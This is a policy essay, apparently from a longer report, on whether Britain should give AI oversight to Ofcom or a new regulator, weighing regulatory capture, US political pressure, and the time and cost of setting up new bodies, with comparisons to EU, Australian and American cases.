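AISI's current setup is close to the job design that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended, because its staff do work that is hard to measure and have no countable cases to draw them away from it. If ministers gave AISI enforcement powers, they would have to protect the testing, perhaps with its own budget and a senior official who answers only for that work. The budget is the stronger protection, because an official without staff could do little to protect the testing.

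Parliament could also make model oversight more visible by having a regulator publish how many serious flaws its examiners found, how many the developers fixed, and how long companies took to report incidents. OpenAI's delay of about three months in reporting the Medicare portal incident would have stood out on the last measure. Publishing such figures can distort the regulator's work, since examiners who must report many flaws have a reason to look for easy ones. Reporting times are harder for the regulator to distort, because the company determines the delay.

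## Capture and political pressure

Capture involves deliberate effort by the industry, whereas an agency can neglect part of its job without anyone outside wanting it to. Supporters of giving AI oversight to Ofcom can argue that a regulator dealing only with AI companies would come to depend on them. Those who prefer to divide the work can argue that companies find two regulators harder to win over than one. Both claims have respectable theory behind them, but much less evidence.

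### Why a regulator of one industry may come to depend on it

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the first federal railway regulator. He thought the regulator would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would favour the railways more as it aged. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that scholars have often used this letter as proof of capture, although it is only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome.

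The political scientist Marver Bernstein turned that prediction into a theory in 1955. In his account, public anger leads legislators to create a regulator, which starts out energetic but inexperienced. The anger then fades and legislators move on, but the regulator still meets the industry every week, and soon hardly anyone else reads its proposals. It begins to avoid disputes and ends up protecting the companies' position.

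In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies while costing each customer a few pence. The companies therefore have a reason to organise and offer politicians votes and money, while the customers barely notice. One of his examples was state limits on truck weights, which helped the railways.

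Jonathan Macey, an American law professor, applied this reasoning to the design of agencies in 1992. An agency that regulates one industry grows and shrinks with it, hears from few other people, and employs staff whose knowledge is worth little elsewhere. If an agency regulates several industries, the others complain when it favours one. Macey thought legislators understood this and might choose a single-industry agency because they wanted that industry to do well.

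This reasoning favours Ofcom, because broadcasters, phone companies and social networks want different things from it. It counts most against a body like Australia's planned regulator, which would deal with a handful of frontier developers. The regulator proposed by the Joint Committee on Human Rights would be less exposed to capture, because it would also hear from hospitals, banks and employers that had bought faulty systems.

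American history gives the argument some support. Bagley told a US Senate committee that after Congress passed economy-wide health and safety laws in the 1970s, it became much harder to argue that industries had acquired federal regulation for their own benefit. But breadth probably protects an organisation better than it protects a team. Ofcom's chatbot staff would deal mainly with chatbot companies, and complaints from other companies Ofcom regulates, such as Royal Mail, would not make them tougher on Character.AI.

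### Why several regulators may be harder to win over

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, reached a different conclusion using an economic model in which regulators might put their own interests first. A regulator learns something about a company that the government cannot see, and the company offers her a favour to keep quiet. The government has to make honesty worth more to her than the favour. If several regulators each know only part of this information, each may have to settle for a smaller favour, which the government can beat more cheaply.

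Splitting oversight between two regulators can make bribery easier to deter, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer wants to hide a flaw in its model. Hiding it is worth £10 million to the developer if its record is otherwise clean, but only £4 million if a different fault has already been found. A single regulator would know whether there was another fault, and could ask for up to £10 million if there was none. One of two regulators would not know what the other had found. To be sure that the developer would accept, she could ask for only £4 million, so a reward just above that for reporting the flaw would keep her honest. In practice, the developer is more likely to offer a well-paid job later than cash.

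The risk of capture favours dividing oversight, particularly if Ofcom holds the evidence about an app and an AI regulator holds the evidence about the model. If they shared that evidence, each regulator would have a better idea of how much its silence was worth to the company, but it could also notice if the other concealed something.

Protection against capture fails if companies can choose their regulator. Carpenter and Moss describe how American banks could pick a legal form that put them under the least rigorous regulator. A strict regulator risked losing banks and the fees they paid. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they oversaw. An AI company that relabels its therapy chatbot to avoid the medicines regulator is trying something similar.

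Carrigan and Poole (2015) concluded that legal independence from ministers helps a regulator build expertise and make lasting decisions, but that it can also weaken accountability and raise the risk of capture.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss thought that people diagnosed capture far too easily. By their definition, capture happens only when an industry deliberately and repeatedly moves regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges it should meet three tests:

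- They should set out what the public interest requires, in a way that others can challenge.
- They should show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry.
- They should show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Proving regulatory capture takes more than showing that companies had a motive or benefited. For example, the US communications regulator made a series of decisions that suited the industry, and just over a year later a commissioner with a pivotal vote left for a senior job at Comcast. Carpenter and Moss called capture plausible in that case but not proven. Their closest American example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' routes, and even there they found capture hard to prove. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, called their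 definition exceptionally demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is.

They also distinguished strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than harm. So proof that companies had softened some of Ofcom's codes would be a good reason to reform Ofcom, but not necessarily to give its work to another body.

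*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992), one of the few studies to measure capture among working regulators, found three separate kinds of captured attitude among Australian nursing home inspectors. Some identified with the industry, some sympathised with particular homes' problems in meeting the standards, and some were not very tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Past jobs did not predict the other two attitudes, but hoping for a future job in the industry did.

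Neither inspectors' attitudes nor their job histories did much to explain how tough they were in practice. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on people's situation than on their background, and that banning moves between industry and regulator was a flawed policy. They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave over time, so a regulator can grow softer even if no inspector changes their mind.

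The study covered one inspectorate, and nursing homes are far smaller and more numerous than frontier AI developers. Later events suggest that politics at higher levels of government mattered more than the inspectors' attitudes. The federal government began the inspections in 1987 and meant to raise the standards as homes improved. Consumer groups then turned to other issues, and two rival industry associations competed to resist the inspectors. By 1994 officials had dropped the plan and were treating the standards as minimums.

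The table applies Carpenter and Moss's tests to that case and to three cases about AI and online safety.

| Case | Did policy move away from the public interest? | Did the industry cause it? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home standards | Yes, if homes could have met higher ones | Industry associations opposed higher standards, but a recession and a weak government also played a part | Closest to capture |
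| Ofcom's slow start on online safety | Disputed, since the law requires many of the steps that took the time | Companies have sued, but mostly after the delays | Unproven |
| Britain's missing AI bill | Yes, if MPs are right about the gaps in the law | Leading developers supported the earlier voluntary approach, which does not show that they caused the delay | Unproven |
| Anthropic's draft bill in the US | No, because Congress has not passed it | Anthropic drafted and circulated it | An attempt to influence the law, not capture |

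### Influence and sincere agreement

Suppose a developer tells government examiners that one of their tests of its model's hacking ability is unrealistic, and the examiners drop the test. They may have given in, or the developer may have been right, since it knows the model best. Carpenter and Moss call one version of this problem cultural capture, in which officials who spend their working lives with an industry pick up its assumptions and may not realise that it has influenced them.

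Engstrom (2013) argued that capture is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition between ideas. Almost anyone can present a policy as serving the public. Close ties between regulators and industry can also be useful. For example, an examiner on good terms with a developer's engineers may hear about a problem weeks before a formal report arrives. Reiss (2012) argued that such ties can either serve or harm the public, and that evidence is needed to determine which.

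When examiners change a test after a developer objects to it, outsiders can look for signs of capture. It is reassuring if others can check the developer's evidence, if independent researchers agree with it, and if the examiners sometimes tighten a test after talking to a company. It is more worrying if every change makes the tests easier to pass.

Ofcom's caution is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) observed that the Act's supporters find Ofcom too slow and risk-averse, while its critics complain about the removal of legitimate posts and burdens on small forums. Ofcom told a Lords committee that it must consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and let companies respond to its decisions. Smith thought a regime requiring dozens of documents was always likely to take years. Ofcom's slowness could therefore come from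 capture or from an honest effort to follow these rules.

The threat of lawsuits makes capture harder to identify. Carpenter and Moss list fear of legal or political retaliation among the ways industries capture regulators. If Ofcom drops a measure because Meta might sue, outsiders seldom know whether the measure was lawful, in which case the public loses, or whether a court would have struck it down, in which case Ofcom is obeying the law.

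### Where AI companies have leverage

AISI is the clearest case of dependence on companies, because they can withdraw from its tests. Staff may consider that risk before publishing a harsh finding, even if no company has threatened to withdraw. A legal right of access would remove much of this leverage, whether an existing regulator or a new body held that right. Ofcom and eSafety are less exposed because they can demand information by law, though companies still know far more than the regulators about what to ask for.

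Companies can also gain leverage through the job prospects of oversight staff. Most of the private-sector jobs that need AISI examiners' skills are at the kind of company whose models they test. Makkai and Braithwaite's finding about hopes of a future job is therefore more worrying for frontier oversight than for most inspection work. Officials can be influenced without making a deal, just by noticing which former colleagues got hired. But a company may also want to hire the toughest examiner because she is the best, which would reward her for being strict.

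Politicians also move into industry. Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. Chicago Booth, a business school, noted that critics of such moves had relied largely on anecdotes, though researchers had begun to collect data.

Industry experience does not always make a regulator soft. Julie Inman Grant worked for Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe before she became eSafety Commissioner, and she has since taken X to court and required Microsoft to answer her questions. A ban on hiring from AI companies would exclude many of the people who can examine frontier models. Makkai and Braithwaite's conclusion suggests changing the situations regulators work in instead. A regulator could rotate examiners between developers, have a second team check each finding, and separate the staff who negotiate access from those who judge the model.

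Companies can have the most lasting influence when legislators are designing the regulator, because even an honest official cannot use a power the law leaves out. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

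The advocates worried about what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies make regulation weaker than the public interest requires. Stigler worried about the opposite, rules so heavy that they keep competitors out. Both could happen with AI. A costly approval system might suit a large developer that can afford it and exclude a start-up, while a weak system might suit them both.

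Creating a new AI regulator would give companies more to lobby over than extending Ofcom's remit, because Parliament would have to settle every power, penalty and definition at once. Ministers can bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act through regulations, which gives companies less to lobby over. But this route also gives Parliament and the public less chance to see who asked for what, and companies can lobby ministers privately.

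### The duty to promote growth

The Deregulation Act 2015 requires the British regulators it covers to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth, and in particular to act only when action is needed and proportionate. Ministers extended this duty to Ofcom in 2024. Under the government's guidance, regulators should not pursue growth at the expense of necessary protections.

The duty does not require Ofcom to approve anything, but it gives companies an argument that Ofcom has to consider. A chatbot provider could argue that strict age checks would drive investment abroad, and Ofcom would need a reasoned answer. This is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because Parliament imposed the duty openly and voters can remove the politicians responsible. It may still push decisions toward what companies want.

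Ministers can put more pressure on a regulator by replacing its chair than by giving it a legal duty. In January 2025, while pressing regulators to do more for growth, they replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The authority's remit covers the whole economy, but that did not protect it. A new AI regulator would probably get the growth duty too, and ministers would choose its chair.

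### Pressure from Washington

The American government is now pressing both online safety regulators, partly on behalf of the companies they regulate. In Australia, the dispute goes back to a 2024 stabbing in a church in Wakeley, Sydney. eSafety wanted X to remove a video of the attack worldwide, but dropped its case against X later that year. According to the United States Studies Centre's *What does the US Congress want with Australia's eSafety Commissioner?*, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, included the case among his complaints in a letter.

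Jordan wrote to Inman Grant on 18 November 2025 that his committee was considering laws to stop foreign rules from silencing Americans in the US or severely burdening American companies (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). He called her a "noted zealot for global takedowns" and asked her to testify by 2 December, according to the BBC's *US congress calls Australia's internet regulator to testify*. Her office replied that she answered to Australia's minister and Parliament, and that nothing it did stopped American companies from showing Americans whatever they liked.

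Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, later faced the threat of being held in contempt of Congress. Biometric Update's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner stands firm in face of US demands* reported that she considered her work unfinished. The United States Studies Centre pointed out that the congressional committee does not speak for American foreign policy, but the American ambassador has since criticised the duty of care. *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap warned that the bill would lead to censorship, which Inman Grant rejected. Parliament passed the bill about two weeks later. American pressure did not stop Australia from expanding its narrow online safety regulator, which had strong political support at home.

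Britain has faced trade threats as well. Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that ministers signalled in August 2026 that they might reconsider the digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American companies, after President Trump threatened a 100% tariff. PoliticsHome's *UK Reprimanded Over Social Media Laws By US Diplomats* (2026) reported that on 14 September American diplomats called British officials to the embassy and rebuked them over the Online Safety Act and the planned social media ban. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported that, days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats had tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms.

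This pressure falls on ministers, so it would be much the same whichever regulator enforced the rules. It has not stopped them from extending Ofcom's remit, since they opened the chatbot consultation less than three months after the embassy meeting. They could still weaken the proposals or delay the regulations without giving a reason.

American courts affect Ofcom more directly. *Tariffs and conditions apply* (Jitendra, 2026) reports that Ofcom's unpaid fines on the message board 4chan have reached £520,000. Dame Melanie Dawes told MPs in October that companies had paid only two of 11 online safety fines. Ofcom's annual report lists more than 11, perhaps because some companies received more than one penalty. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the sites had blocked British users and three were running unchanged.

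Dawes accepted that Ofcom would at some point have to give up on collecting its fines if foreign courts got in the way. A federal court in Washington had remarked that 4chan could seek the protection of American courts if Ofcom tried to collect them in the United States. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treated Dawes's evidence as an admission of defeat, but he is a lawyer who sued Ofcom in that case. He also supports two bills in Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, which would let Americans sue foreign regulators over their orders.

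A new AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a small American companion app. It would have more leverage over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have offices in London and business to lose, but the American government also has more reason to defend them.

Public support may give ministers some room to resist pressure. ThinkLabour, a think tank close to the Labour Party, ran a survey experiment in which it told some respondents that acting against online harms might lead to tariffs or the loss of access to social networks. Jitendra reported that support fell among these respondents, but a majority still wanted action. The experiment did not measure how people would react if prices actually rose.

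### Whether a narrow agency is easier to disable

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, is the best recent test of how a dedicated regulator fares under hostile politicians. Reformers thought the bank regulators previously responsible for consumer protection had put banks' interests first, and wanted an agency with no other purpose than protecting consumers. Congress funded it through the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, and let the president remove its director only for good cause.

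By its own count, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had won about $21 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers by 2025. Financial companies disliked it intensely, which is reasonable evidence that they had not captured it. But the Supreme Court struck down the director's job protection in 2020, so a new president could replace the one person in charge.

President Trump fired the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in February 2025. The Bureau's new acting head told staff to stop most of their work and declined its next payment from the Federal Reserve. In April he tried to lay off about 1,500 of roughly 1,700 employees, but lawsuits delayed the cuts. That summer Congress cut the Bureau's funding cap by almost half. The Bureau still existed in law, but its leaders had dropped many of its cases.

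The Bureau was easy to disable partly because it was narrow. Most of the companies it regulated would have welcomed its closure, and closing it disrupted little that they needed. Banks, by contrast, rely on the Federal Reserve to run payment systems and lend in emergencies. Ofcom has a similar advantage, because mobile networks and broadcasters would suffer if nobody managed the radio spectrum. Frontier developers might not miss an AI regulator unless its approval helped them sell their products.

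A broad remit does not always protect an agency, however. The US Department of Education had many functions and still lost nearly half its staff in 2025. The British government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator, a small body that covers one industry, and move most of its work to the much broader Financial Conduct Authority. That work is meant to continue, but with less independence and visibility. These few cases cannot show how often narrow agencies fare worse, and popular ones such as eSafety can do well.

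Cuts to AI oversight are also easier to make quietly inside a broad agency. Ministers could keep Ofcom intact but let its budget for AI models shrink, and the mobile networks it regulates would have no reason to complain. Closing a separate AI regulator would probably take an Act of Parliament and a public debate. Parliament could fund either body through a levy on developers that ministers cannot divert, but the Bureau's protected funding did not help it once its acting head refused the money.

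## How long a new body takes and what it costs

People who want to widen an existing regulator's remit usually argue that this is faster and cheaper than building a new one. Britain has already tested the claim about speed. In 2019, ministers consulted the public on whether a new or an existing body should regulate online harms. They chose Ofcom, an existing regulator, partly because they thought it could make quick progress. The first duties took effect almost six years after the consultation opened.

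### The Online Safety Act's timeline

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | Ministers publish a white paper on online harms |
| February 2020 | They say they are inclined to choose Ofcom |
| December 2020 | They confirm the choice |
| May 2021 | They publish a draft bill |
| March 2022 | The bill enters Parliament |
| October 2023 | The Online Safety Act becomes law |
| December 2024 | Ofcom publishes its first codes, on illegal content |
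| January 2025 | Age-check duties begin for services that publish their own pornography |
| March 2025 | Duties on illegal content begin |
| July 2025 | Duties to protect children begin |

Very little of this time went on the regulator. Ministers took 20 months to settle on Ofcom, but they were also working out what the law should cover during those months. The bill then spent 19 months in Parliament under three prime ministers, during which ministers dropped its duties on legal material that might harm adults. A new regulator would have had to wait just as long for the policy to be settled and the bill to pass.

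The illegal content duties took effect 17 months after the Online Safety Act became law, and an existing regulator should have an advantage in that period. Ofcom had prepared in advance and opened its first consultation on codes two weeks after the Act passed, when a newly created body would still have been setting itself up. Governments can avoid this delay by creating a new regulator early. Parliament set up Ofcom with a short Act in 2002, more than a year before the Communications Act 2003 gave it its main powers, so it could hire staff while MPs were still debating the rules.

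My guess is that using Ofcom saved several months, perhaps a year, out of six.

Small extensions are quicker, but can still take more than a year to apply to companies. Ofcom took 14 months from the Act to write its first codes. If the chatbot regulations arrive in 2027 as planned and their codes take as long, companies would not have to follow the regulations until 2028. Ministers could shorten the wait by letting some duties start without a code, though companies would then have more room to argue about what the duties mean.

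### AISI's first year

The AI Security Institute started work much faster. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million of initial funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November (ministers gave it its current name in 2025). By May 2024, when Ofcom was still consulting on its first codes, the institute had published test results for five large models.

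AISI could move that quickly because it needed no Act. It is part of a government department and its tests are voluntary, so nobody had to define which companies the law covered, consult on their duties, or arrange appeals. AISI lacks a regulator's powers, so its speed is poor evidence that Britain could have an AI regulator within a year.

AISI's example does suggest, however, that it is sensible to build testing capacity before legislating. AISI already has examiners and methods. If Parliament passed a law giving a regulator a right of access to frontier models, the regulator could use both from the first day, whether it was AISI itself or a separate body for which AISI did the testing.

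### One deadline for 27 governments

The EU's AI Act allows a fairer comparison than anything in Britain, because 27 governments had the same job and the same deadline. By 2 August 2025, each had to name two kinds of authority, using existing bodies or new ones. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on sale and acts against companies that break the rules. A notifying authority approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. The comparison covers only deployment-level oversight, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

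Most EU governments were late in naming the authorities that the AI Act requires. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that a majority were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, Italy's in October, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026. In March 2026, the European Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, published a count dated 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Nine countries had named both authorities, 12 had partly done so and six had named neither.

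Germany chose an existing regulator, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). It oversees telecoms, energy, post and railways, and since 2024 it has co-ordinated enforcement of the Digital Services Act in Germany, so it is the nearest European equivalent to Ofcom taking on AI. The cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026, six months after the deadline, and the law took effect on 29 July. The agency now receives complaints and supervises AI in areas such as education and worker management. Regulators that already know a field, such as the financial regulator BaFin, supervise AI there, which Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls a hybrid approach.

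Germany had an early election in February 2025, which explains some of the delay. Dividing the work also took detailed drafting. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), lists 25 kinds of financial business that BaFin will supervise. It also sets out a procedure for cases where the agency suspects the tax authorities of breaking the rules. If the agency and the finance ministry cannot agree on what to do, the ministry takes over the case, which is odd because it would then be supervising its own staff.

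Spain started early on a specialist agency, which a budget law authorised in December 2021, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Twenty months later, the agency's statute appeared in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2023), and by mid-2024 the government was presenting the agency's headquarters in A Coruña, according to La Moncloa's *AESIA*. Spain therefore had its agency well before the deadline, but the cabinet did not send Congress the bill setting out how AI supervision will work until 26 May 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026). The bill was with a committee that summer.

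In 2025 Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, and it then created a central statutory office to co-ordinate them. The government released an outline of the law on 4 February 2026 (Werner, *Ireland Moves to Establish AI Office Under 2026 Bill*, 2026). It published the bill on 17 June, and the president signed it on 21 July. Parliament made no amendments, which somewhat surprised Matheson (*Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law*, 2026). The office had a chief executive by the end of July, less than six months after the government released the outline.

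The office's role helps explain the speed. It is the contact point for the Commission and the public, gives other authorities access to technical experts, and supports their joint investigations. Existing regulators keep the power to fine companies. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), the Irish law adds nothing to what the EU already requires of companies. The EU had settled the difficult arguments years earlier, but Britain would have to settle them itself in an AI bill.

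### Whether the choice of body explains the delays

The data offer some support for using existing regulators. All nine countries that had finished by June 2026 relied on existing bodies, while Poland's proposed new commission was still waiting for approval by the upper house of parliament.

But most of the late countries had also picked existing bodies. Belgium expects its telecoms regulator to do most of the work, and Austria has pointed towards its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, but neither had formally named an authority. Sweden, Portugal and Romania had chosen telecoms regulators and were still only partway through the process. Choosing an existing body seems to help a little, but it does not guarantee that a country will be on time. Nine countries are too few to rule out other explanations, such as governments that want a quick result being more likely to pick a body they already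 have. Most countries were held up by the need to pass a law, which both routes require.

Technical standards were late as well as authorities, but the EU has since made the delays matter less by postponing some of the Act's rules. Under amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, the rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI built into products like medical devices will follow in August 2028, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026).

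Some rules were not postponed. Since 2 August 2026, authorities have been able to enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and most of its transparency rules, including the requirement to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. A country without an authority has nobody to enforce these rules. The amendments also ban tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, and companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

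### What reorganisations have cost

Nobody has measured the cost of creating an AI regulator, so the best evidence is what British governments have spent on reorganising themselves. The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) identified 93 reorganisations between May 2005 and June 2009 and surveyed the 51 most significant. It put their gross cost at £780 million, an average of about £15 million each. Staff costs made up 41% of this, mostly from redundancies and from raising some people's pay to match their new colleagues'. IT cost another £153 million.

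These numbers are rough. The organisations reported £550 million, including £140 million not yet spent. Where answers were missing or poor, the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the other £230 million from the costs of similar reorganisations. The auditors thought the total was still too low because it left out costs such as planning, passing legislation and the slow first months of a new organisation. A third of the organisations reported a temporary fall in productivity.

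The average is also an imperfect guide to the cost of a new AI regulator. The National Audit Office counted only four completely new organisations among the 51 reorganisations, and most of the others merged or split existing ones. A new AI regulator with no predecessor would have no redundancies to pay for. One that combined AISI with part of Ofcom would be much more like the expensive reorganisations, and the more complex mergers typically cost over £25 million.

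Anne White and Patrick Dunleavy reached a similar figure using a different method in the Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010). They interviewed 34 officials and other experts. Because Whitehall had kept no proper records, they reconstructed the costs of four new departments from annual reports, staffing statistics and committee hearings. The departments for energy and climate change and for universities cost a little over £15 million each. The environment and food department cost £31 million, and the Department for Work and Pensions cost £173 million.

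Most of the last figure was for pay. The Department for Work and Pensions brought together staff on two different pay scales, and aligning them cost about £140 million, according to Civil Service World's *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*. Setting up the department cost only £9 million. Merging AISI into Ofcom would raise the same question of whose pay to match, but the cost would be far smaller because that department was so large.

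White and Dunleavy also found that a new department takes at least two years to settle down and three or more to start producing the expected benefits. These timings are probably a better guide to an AI regulator than their cost figures. A prime minister can create a department overnight, and the energy department's team had one night to prepare. But a regulator with powers over companies needs an Act, which is slow but leaves time to plan. The National Audit Office found that arm's length bodies, which include most regulators, had an average of 16 months between the announcement of a change and the change itself.

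The Institute for Government later added an estimate of lost productivity, which assumed that a fifth of staff become 20% less productive for ten months. That is about 3.3% of a year's pay bill, or roughly £5 million for an organisation with Ofcom's staff costs. The assumption is a cautious guess. The institute's later figure of £15 million for direct costs also seems to come from the 2010 study, as the TaxPayers' Alliance's *What does civil service reorganisation mean for taxpayers?* pointed out, so it is not new evidence.

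Extending an existing regulator costs money too. The German government expects the Federal Network Agency to need 43 posts, €3 million in one-off spending and about €12.5 million a year. It expects spending across all the federal and state authorities involved to be about €49 million a year. Governments have a poor record with forecasts of this kind. When British ministers set out to abolish 262 public bodies, the auditors warned that the transition could cost up to £830 million, almost twice the original estimate (Johnstone, 2012, *Whitehall underestimates costs of scrapping quangos, says NAO*).

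£15 million in 2010 is something like £24 million today, well under half the annual cost of either AISI or Ofcom's online safety work. Even if the estimate is out by a factor of two, starting a new regulator would cost less than one year of running it. Ofcom's absorption of the premium-rate phone regulator suggests that sharing a finance department and a personnel office saves a modest amount. Cost is therefore a weak reason to prefer either option, though it would matter more if Britain were planning a tiny body, because fixed costs would then take up much of its budget.

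### American choices

New York's RAISE Act puts an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Neither Britain nor Australia seems to have considered this approach. The legislature passed the Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

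A bank regulator is a better fit for AI oversight than it might appear. The department is used to supervising a few very large companies, handling their confidential information and asking what could go badly wrong. It already makes financial firms report cyberattacks within 72 hours. It lacks people who understand AI models, and the office will have to compete with other employers to recruit them. The office will not have to set up a payroll or find a building, but about 18 months will still have passed between the legislature's vote and the law taking effect.

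By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law. One, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

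The Commerce Department is a plausible home for AI oversight because it already controls exports of advanced chips and houses the federal centre that tests AI models. However, its main purpose is to help American business, and Carrigan's research on agencies that must both support and restrain the same companies is a reason for caution. A regulator inside the department with its own budget and leadership would be less exposed to this conflict than an ordinary office.

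### Delay against the pace of AI

The Online Safety Act began as a response to social media, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022 while the bill was still in Parliament. When the Act became law 11 months later, it did not cover ChatGPT properly. Similarly, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. A law that takes a long time to pass can be out of date before anyone enforces it, and this is a stronger argument against delay in AI than in building safety.

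A delay matters more for some jobs than for others. Chatbots are harming users now, so even the few months an existing regulator might save are worth having. If Parliament later decides that an AI regulator should do this work, it can transfer the staff and codes to it.

Frontier models are different because Ofcom has no relevant powers to extend, so it would need a new law just as a new body would. British ministers have been promising such a law since 2024, but the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention an AI bill, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026). After nearly two years of delay, nobody has reached the question of who the regulator should be. Australia has answered that question, but so far it has only announced its planned regulator.

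If a British bill entered Parliament in 2027 and moved at the Online Safety Act's speed, its main duties would begin in 2030. At Ireland's speed they would begin the same year, but only because Ireland's law left the hard parts to the EU. A realistic date is around 2030, and it depends much more on how many duties the bill contains than on which body regulates.

Ministers could therefore save the most time by keeping the first law narrow. Prior approval of models would need examiners, standards and an appeals process, and starting before the staff were in place could cause queues like those at the Building Safety Regulator. A duty to report serious incidents, like the one Australia plans, would need much less. Ten people could probably receive and interpret the reports, and they could start work at AISI while Parliament decided where to put them permanently.
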